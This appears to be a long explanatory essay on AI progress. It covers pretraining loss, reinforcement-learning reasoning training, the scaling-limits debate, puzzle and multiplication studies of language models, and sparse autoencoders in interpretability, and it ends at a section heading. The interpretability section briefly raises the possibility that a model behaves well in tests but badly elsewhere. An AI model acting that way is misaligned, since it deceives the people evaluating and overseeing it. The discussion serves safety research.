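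For two years, outsiders could not check whether pretraining had slowed down. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The typical probability (geometric mean) that a model assigned to the right next token therefore rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the recent model.

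The loss fell very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The first line implies a total fall of only about 0.07 over more than three years, which is less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So the reports of late 2024 seem to have described a real slowdown, at least at OpenAI.

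Raschka thinks the chart confirms that pretraining never plateaued and only became boring as attention moved to other kinds of training. The figures for 2026 support him better than those for 2023 to 2025. The chart can't show why progress was slow in the slow years. It plots the models by date, and Raschka says he would love to see them plotted by training computation instead. OpenAI sold some models from those years for much less than GPT-4, so they were probably smaller, and a company that spends less on each model will see less progress in its loss. More computation, better methods or a larger share of code in the training text could each have contributed to the acceleration.

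### Reasoning training

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known product of a second stage of training that rewards correct answers. This stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The model writes out its reasoning, often at great length, before it answers.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of the method in January 2025. The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, and a program checks each final answer, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then receives the score

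(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely. This method requires no examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek applied it to a pretrained model that had received no other training, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Because the pretrained network was the same before and after, this is much cleaner evidence for the value of the second stage than a comparison between two products.

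If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it one time in a thousand has only a 1.6 per cent chance. Reasoning training therefore depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally, which helps explain why it became so effective only after years of larger pretraining runs.

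The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, choosing the values that make the expected score, σ(a(C − D)), best fit the results. σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so a model is expected to score 50 per cent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on this index.

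Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Measured by ability instead of loss, progress was unusually fast during the period when people were reporting that it had hit a wall.

It is uncertain how much of the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best score among all the downloadable models (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). That would mean about half the improvement came from methods other than pretraining. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

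Mathematics shows the change most clearly. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that can take a specialist hours or days, and no model solved more than 2 per cent of them. The best model scored about 5 per cent on a harder tier added in July 2025. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported for Fortune that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

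### Was it the same approach?

When a new training method ends a stall, the old approach may have had a limit that the new method escaped, or the new method may be a repair within the same approach. The history of backpropagation only partly helps to decide which, because researchers fixed vanishing gradients by making the training signal reach the lower layers, and kept the same networks and the same kind of task. Reasoning training keeps the network but changes its task from predicting text to producing correct answers. Critics who argue that the old approach had reached a limit therefore have a stronger case here than they would have had in 2012.

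Chollet thinks the old approach was limited. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough and argued that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced its results. In June 2024, when he and Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving ARC, he had predicted that larger language models would not solve it. He said a solution would have to adapt to each new puzzle, probably by using a neural network to guide a search through possible programs. His prediction about larger models held up well, since GPT-4.5 still scored only about 10 per cent. His description of the solution was at best roughly right. He suspected that o3 searched among many lines of reasoning, much as a chess program searches among moves, but OpenAI's researchers described it as a single language model with more reinforcement learning.

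Marcus also says he was right, for a different reason. He had long recommended systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, and in 2025 he argued that o3 was such a hybrid because it could write and run computer code. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra lends him some support, since the model described each game in logical rules and invented a compact notation for planning its moves. But Astra did this in its own notes, and it achieved its 99.9 per cent result without the separate programming workspace that ARC Prize provided in another experiment, so it did not need an outside symbolic program. It also wrote the rules itself, whereas Cyc's staff would have written them for it. If a network that learns to write symbols counts as a hybrid, GPT-3 was already one, and Marcus's warnings about pure neural networks would not have applied to it.

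The laboratories tend to draw the boundary widely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the various methods in use are mostly "*harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data. On this view, reasoning training draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues reported some evidence for this in 2025. When they gave pretrained models hundreds of attempts at each problem, the models eventually solved as many problems as their reasoning-trained versions, or more. Reinforcement learning had apparently made good solutions more frequent without creating many new ones. Still, a model that finds the answer once in 256 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was correct, doesn't have the ability in any useful sense. It is also hard to believe that a pretrained model would have produced a proof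 of the Riemann hypothesis by guessing a realistic number of times.

The laboratories had also made predictions. OpenAI released o1 with a chart showing that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning or more time spent on each problem. Obsolete fairly objected that the chart gave no absolute figures for computation and that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation used. But the chart implied that further increases would produce better results, and three months later o3 did produce them. In Lakatos's terms, this was a progressive change to the protective belt. Altman's expectation for Orion, a larger pretraining run, had meanwhile failed.

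Each of these positions is defensible only within a particular boundary:

| What counts as the approach | Result by late 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A network that only predicts text and answers at once | About 10% on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-4.5 | Scores that stay low while the loss falls |
| The same network with reinforcement learning, but no outside programs | Over 99% on ARC-AGI-3 | Scores that stay low as the reinforcement learning increases |
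| Any system that contains a large trained network | The same successes | Almost nothing |

On the narrow definition, the ARC record is fairly good evidence of a limit at realistic cost. It is not conclusive, because networks that only predict text have improved since GPT-4.5, and the examples of plain language models in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* are GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, both from early 2025. The obvious test would be to give ARC-AGI-1 to a pretrained model from late 2026 before any reasoning training. On the middle definition, the methods that ended the stall count as part of the approach.

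If the approach is defined as any system that contains a large trained network, its successes can't show whether pretraining has a limit. If pretraining has a limit, engineers will add whatever is missing, and the system may have an 80 per cent chance of success. If pretraining has no limit, the chance may also be about 80 per cent. By Bayes's rule, success then leaves the probability of a limit unchanged. A critic who calls every successful addition a new approach also makes the claim untestable, because no result could count in favour of the old approach.

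A claim about what an approach can achieve is worth testing only if the person making it defines the approach before the result comes in. Kaplan and colleagues did this in 2020 by naming the kind of network, the training task and the measure, and their claim that larger models would continue to reach a lower loss has held up. Chollet also did this for the half of his forecast that concerned larger language models. In late 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, which Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The bet specifies the tasks but allows any method, so the outcome will show how capable AI is but not which approach was responsible.

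### The case for limits in 2026

The most prominent recent statement that scaling is reaching limits comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts for a report every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds it "running into data and compute constraints", which are pushing the field towards reasoning and longer thinking time. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12 panellists, led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, expect smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase.

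The panel also wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The report came out on 10 November, and 12 days later Pachocki's figures showed that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling faster than ever during the year in which pretraining was supposedly nearing its limits. The figures are some evidence against the panel's view, but the two are compatible if better algorithms caused most of the acceleration, as the panel expected them to, or if OpenAI paid the higher price. The panel's point about computation concerns what companies can afford, which depends on how much a better model is worth to them.

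Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites projections that developers will exhaust the supply of good human text between 2026 and 2032, and suggests that this would limit the whole method. Under the 2020 scaling law, when text is the bottleneck, the loss falls with the 0.095th power of the amount of text. Doubling the supply therefore cuts the loss by only about 6 per cent, and a fixed supply eventually stops progress however large the model becomes. The usual reply is that reinforcement learning generates its own practice material wherever a program can check the answers. That works well for mathematics and programming, but the reply is weaker for history or law, where checking an answer can take as much judgement as writing one.

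Other critics point to uneven abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test was right only 50.1 per cent of the time. Researchers have reported similar gaps on long puzzles and multiplication. These failures are good evidence that high scores in one area do not guarantee competence in another. Whether they are evidence of a limit depends on how long they last, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of spring 2026 looked like evidence at least as strong.

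Sutskever made a more general version of this argument in a late 2025 interview, saying that models generalise far worse than people and need far more examples to learn. ARC Prize, whose tests the models have now passed, does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI either, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not change its standard after the models passed. But it has yet to publish a test for open-ended invention, which it now regards as the next question.

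The loss curve can't show how much further pretraining will go, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges with using loss to monitor progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A flat loss curve would therefore not mean that models had stopped improving. GPT-4o's loss, for example, did not predict o3's abilities.

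Pachocki forecasts further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. If models at that loss can do little that earlier ones could not, that would be better evidence against pretraining than the reports about Orion were, provided someone writes down beforehand which abilities count as transformative.

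## Language models on the Tower of Hanoi and multiplication

Broad benchmarks seldom show why a model failed. Puzzles and arithmetic give researchers more control because a problem can be made longer without changing its rules. Two groups tested language models this way, one in 2023 and the other in 2025, and found that the models handled small problems well but scored close to zero on larger ones. Both groups suspected a basic limitation. Later experiments showed that part of the collapse on the puzzles came from how the models were tested, and that the trouble with multiplication came largely from how they were trained.

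### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task at size n | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
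| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and compared DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning, with V3, which does not. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked each list of moves and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

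On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped at middle sizes. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, every model scored about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, most of them reached that point by nine disks. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as they neared the size at which they failed, even with plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

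### Faults in the test

To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen wrote largely with Claude Opus, estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down a move. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time.

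| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

A list of the moves for 15 disks would take about five times the 64,000 tokens that the models could write, and even the list for 13 disks would exceed that limit. The first version of the Apple paper included towers of more than 12 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revision.

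River Crossing had a worse fault. The team kept the boat at three seats as it added people, but the puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs. Every model fails an impossible puzzle, so by Bayes's rule these failures are not evidence about how capable the models are. The revision dropped these cases too. Shojaee and colleagues replied that their conclusion still held because most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

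Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, which is a fair reason not to treat the programs as evidence of reasoning. But their own experiment had already shown that models fail even when given the procedure, so both results suggest that the models knew what to do but could not carry it out for long enough.

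Output limits can't explain the whole collapse. The first version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models had to write out a full list of moves at every stage of their reasoning, which would have used up their tokens at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models do not work this way, and the corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen then suggested that models chose to cut their answers short, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Some answers did end like that, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before length was a problem.

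### What failed after the corrections

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council corrected these faults in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. It also wrote less per request on the largest towers, so the prospect of a very long answer does not fully explain the drop in reasoning length.

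On River Crossing, the same model solved cases with as many as 100 pairs once the team tested only solvable ones. With four seats, 100 pairs take 197 crossings but hardly any planning, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back without any actor ever being apart from their agent. The hardest case was five pairs with three seats, which has very few solutions. Still, Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and two seats, the case that Shojaee and colleagues had used to defend their conclusion, so the failure on that case was specific to particular models.

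A small chance of error on each move could account for much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. In the table, the chance of a perfect list of moves falls from 73 to 8 per cent between five and eight disks, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. The drop looks more abrupt when difficulty is measured in disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. By the same arithmetic, cutting the error rate tenfold would let a model handle only about three more disks, which could easily look like a stall.

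The real errors are not quite this simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate would not predict. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that small inaccuracies build up in the network's attention mechanism, the part that picks out which earlier tokens matter, and cause a wrong answer when their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, the chance of a correct answer of length c is

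1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 moves, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400.

To test this, Raju and Netrapalli asked three models for the first c moves with ten disks. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied a rule for finding each move. The position of the last 1 in the move's binary number determines which disk moves. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with the last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models' accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the curve well. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves, however, and this one did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. It did fit when they made the model follow a single method of adding. The results support the explanation that errors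 accumulate over the explanation that reasoning suddenly fails, at least on tasks where the model already has the procedure.

Shojaee and colleagues had tested a related explanation. Models normally choose each token with some randomness, and one unlucky choice can spoil a long list of moves. They switched the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out inaccuracies inside the network, which occur even without that randomness.

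If the errors are small and independent, repeating each step should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system requests one move at a time and repeats each request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. Suppose the model is right 99 per cent of the time and there is only one plausible wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes then gives the wrong move about once in a million decisions, and requiring a lead of four gives it about once in 96 million. The system is reliable, but software outside the model keeps track of the disks, so this does not show that a model can produce the full list of moves unaided.

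Voting works less well on Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy and asked for each move separately. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent for any move. On larger Checker Jumping puzzles, its error rate was close to zero for most moves but over 50 per cent for a few, and on those moves adding votes does not correct the mistake. When the model instead predicted eight moves ahead and voted across overlapping predictions, its success rate with 13 checkers a side rose from 0 to 76 per cent. Different models made errors at different positions, so those positions were not harder for all models.

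### Multiplication and the matching of fragments

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar collapse in arithmetic two years before the Apple paper. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell to almost zero for larger numbers. The team also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. One especially long training run cost $50,000 and did not help.

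Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data and had not learned to multiply. The intermediate calculations behind GPT-3's correct answers to new problems had appeared more often in its training data than those behind its wrong answers. GPT-3 also made at least one error in the written working for 82 per cent of its correct answers when multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, an unfamiliar kind of problem, so those answers could not have come from the working alone. This is good evidence about GPT-3, but it does not show that another way of training would have the same result.

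They also argued more generally that small errors compound, so a model will almost always fail at a long enough task. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the error rate per step stays fixed and that the model never catches its own mistakes. It also doesn't show how long a task would have to be for a better model to fail.

### A small model learns nine digits

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. They first trained it on examples that included the working. For 12 × 34, the model learned to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed so that it could start with the units, as people do on paper. They then deleted the first token of the working from the examples, trained the model a little more,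 deleted the next token, and continued until only the question and answer remained. With each deletion, the model had to do more of the calculation internally.

| Model | Method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted, no written steps | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted, with written steps | 77% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small | Trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% |
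| GPT-2 Small | Trained with steps that gradually disappear | 100% | 95% | 99% |

The last two rows use the same network, so its design could not have kept it from multiplying. GPT-2 Small did have a limit, though, because it still needed some of the written steps for 11-digit numbers. The pace of removing those steps also mattered. In a test with seven-digit numbers, deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data gave worse results than deleting eight.

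This result doesn't address part of the 2023 finding. Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length, while Dziri and colleagues had asked whether a model could multiply longer numbers than it had seen in training. A network that can multiply nine-digit numbers may not have learned a procedure that works for ten-digit numbers.

### The links that ordinary training misses

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a two-layer transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers to see what gradual deletion had changed. Trained on answers alone, the network got about 1 per cent right, and a 12-layer version did no better. Trained with gradual deletion, the two-layer network got 100 per cent right.

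The difficulty lies in the middle of the answer. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The running total for column k is

tₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and any remaining digits carry to the next column. For 12 × 34 the totals are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit of the answer depends on one product of digits, but the thousands digit depends on ten, because the carries bring in every column to its right.

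The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Training had settled at a local minimum, where no small change led the network to use the distant digits it was ignoring. In the successful network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved those needed for each column.

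Bai and colleagues then tested the diagnosis. They trained a new two-layer network on answers only, with no written working, but added a penalty for errors in predicting tₖ at every digit. The network reached 99 per cent. As with vanishing gradients in the 1990s, the network could represent the solution but the usual training did not find it. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the repair requires someone to know which intermediate result matters. It would therefore be hard to apply to a task that nobody can break down.

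The claim that a larger network does not help needs qualifying, because it rests on a 12-layer model and about 81,000 examples. MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained for arithmetic, reached 95 per cent accuracy on four-digit multiplication without writing out intermediate steps. Scale can apparently overcome much of the problem, but far less efficiently than a better training signal.

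### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Mathematicians have proved some limits, which no training can remove, on what a transformer can do in a single pass, when it reads the input and answers at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which work like a perceptron's output unit, with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

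Suppose someone repeatedly swaps cups in a row of five, and a transformer must give their final order. If the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the neighbouring class NC¹, as most experts believe, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for sequences of every length. If the transformer can write down the order after each swap, it needs only the previous line and the next swap to produce each new line. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists later refinements.

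| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs about what transformers can compute with written steps assume a slightly idealised transformer, and a polynomial number of steps can still be far too many to run in practice. Even so, written steps get around the limits proved for transformers much as hidden units got around the exclusive-or theorem, which stopped applying once a network had a single hidden unit.

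Adding layers as the input grows can also help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links, which a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot do. Doubling the input length then requires only a constant number of extra layers, while widening the layers instead would require a drastic increase in width.

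These theorems do not explain the failures at multiplication. Dziri and colleagues note that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they do not predict how many digits it takes for a given model to fail.

### Results from 2026

Models that write out their reasoning now multiply long numbers reliably. In a comparison in *Sketchpad* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 20 problems correctly at every length tested, from two digits to 20. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, got only three of the 20 longest products right. Bai and colleagues had warned that commercial models may get such results by using tools like a calculator. But the two leading models probably did the work in text, because both made a few mistakes on the longest sums, up to 1,000 digits, that a calculator program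 would not have made.

A model that solves all 20 problems could still have a true accuracy of only about 86 per cent. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products. Even at 86 per cent accuracy, a model working this way would leave an uncorrected error in fewer than one in 2,500 of those products. Dziri and colleagues wrote that telling a model to work step by step could not overcome the problem. That was wrong for numbers of this size, though it described the models of 2023 well.

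Progress has been much slower when models multiply without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), whose tests included Claude Opus 4.5, reports that most models get over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplication problems right but that leading models cannot do five-digit multiplication. GPT-2 Small, a far smaller network, learned nine-digit multiplication after special training. The general-purpose models' failure is therefore poor evidence about what a transformer can do in one pass.

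There is less evidence on the Tower of Hanoi. The latest published tests seem to be Pushkin and Abbé's from March 2026, whose newest model was GPT-5.2, so it is unclear how many disks a GPT-6 model can handle in one answer. Long chains of dependent steps still cause trouble on other tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for simulated three-dimensional worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as it did on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a program that lets it run and revise its code. Its ARC-AGI-3 score also depended heavily on the set-up.

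### Checks before calling a failure a limit

Most of the faults in these studies were unrelated to AI theory. Researchers could have found several of them with a few lines of code, and these easier checks come first.

| Check | How to run it | Result that points away from a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone solve it? | Run an exact solver on every test case | Some cases have no solution |
| Is there room for the answer? | Compare the shortest correct answer with the output allowance | The answer does not fit |
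| Does the score hide partial success? | Record the accuracy of each step and the place of the first error | Steps stay about equally accurate as the problem grows |
| Does the wording matter? | Ask for the same result in several formats | Accuracy changes sharply |
| Which part fails? | Supply the method, then ask for single steps from correct positions | The model does each step correctly |
| Did training teach the skill? | Train a small network of the same design, with help on intermediate results | The small network learns the task |
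| Does a theorem apply? | Compare its assumptions with the system as people use it | The proof covers one pass, but the system writes steps |

Testing whether a differently worded prompt improves a model's results is inexpensive and can reveal a lot. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, with each digit's place labeled. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one.

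A success on one of these checks can be more conclusive than a failure. When GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers in one pass, it showed that a network of that size could do so, even though other training runs had failed at four digits. A small network that fails to learn a task may fail only because nobody has found the right training signal.

Researchers also have to make sure that a check does not change the goal. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves tests whether a model knows a method, not whether it can follow one. A company that lets its models run code may care only about the program. The list matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long argument correctly in its own reasoning, and the models of 2025 still failed at this after the faults in the test were removed. An error rate per move that stopped falling from one generation of models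 to the next, even with training aimed at reducing it, would be stronger evidence of a limit.

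## Mechanistic interpretability

Bai and colleagues looked inside a small network and worked out why it failed at multiplication. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what neural networks in general do in terms of their internal parts. Safety researchers took it up because a model that behaves well in tests may behave badly elsewhere, and its answers alone may not reveal this. The field grew quickly, but two of its leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, later gave priority to a different goal.

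### Why single neurons are hard to read

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they wanted to reverse-engineer a transformer's computations, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". In the same passage, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they hoped to anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He bet that the field would reach that goal within five to ten years, but worried that AI would become too powerful before then.

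A programmer can understand source code one part at a time. The obvious parts of a neural network are its neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition. On this view a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at any time, they seldom interfere. Here is an invented layer with two neurons and three concepts:

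| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A bridge at strength 5 produces the activations 3 and 4. Neuron 1 responds to both cats and bridges, so someone who watches only that neuron can't tell which one is present.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer. The autoencoder turns each x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of which should be zero. Each entry in the list is called a feature and has its own direction d, with a length of 1. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction x̂. (Constants that both steps add are left out here.) Training minimises

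‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The reconstruction term measures how far x̂ is from the real activations, and the sparsity term penalizes every active feature. Afterwards, people look at the passages where a feature was most active and try to say what it represents.

Suppose the activations are 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table. The cat direction at strength 3 plus the car direction at strength 4 reconstructs the activations perfectly, and so does the bridge direction at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.7 for the cat and car and 0.5 for the bridge, so training favours the bridge. If λ is 2, the bridge at strength 4 gives the lowest total, 9, from an error of 1 and a penalty of 8. The exact reconstruction at strength 5 has a total of 10. A heavy penalty therefore distorts the strengths. OpenAI's version avoids this by dropping the penalty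 and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

If the picture really contained a cat and a car, though, the autoencoder would still favour a bridge. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how serious this kind of problem is on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder than the artificial data, but the result shows that a good reconstruction can come from the wrong parts.

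The sparsity term can also stop a feature from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose one feature represents animals and another, at right angles to it, represents what is specific to dogs. A dog that activates both at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. If training merges the two directions into a single dog feature, the penalty drops to 1.41λ. The animal feature then stays off for dogs, so anyone who uses it to detect animals will miss them. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes further faults.

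### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

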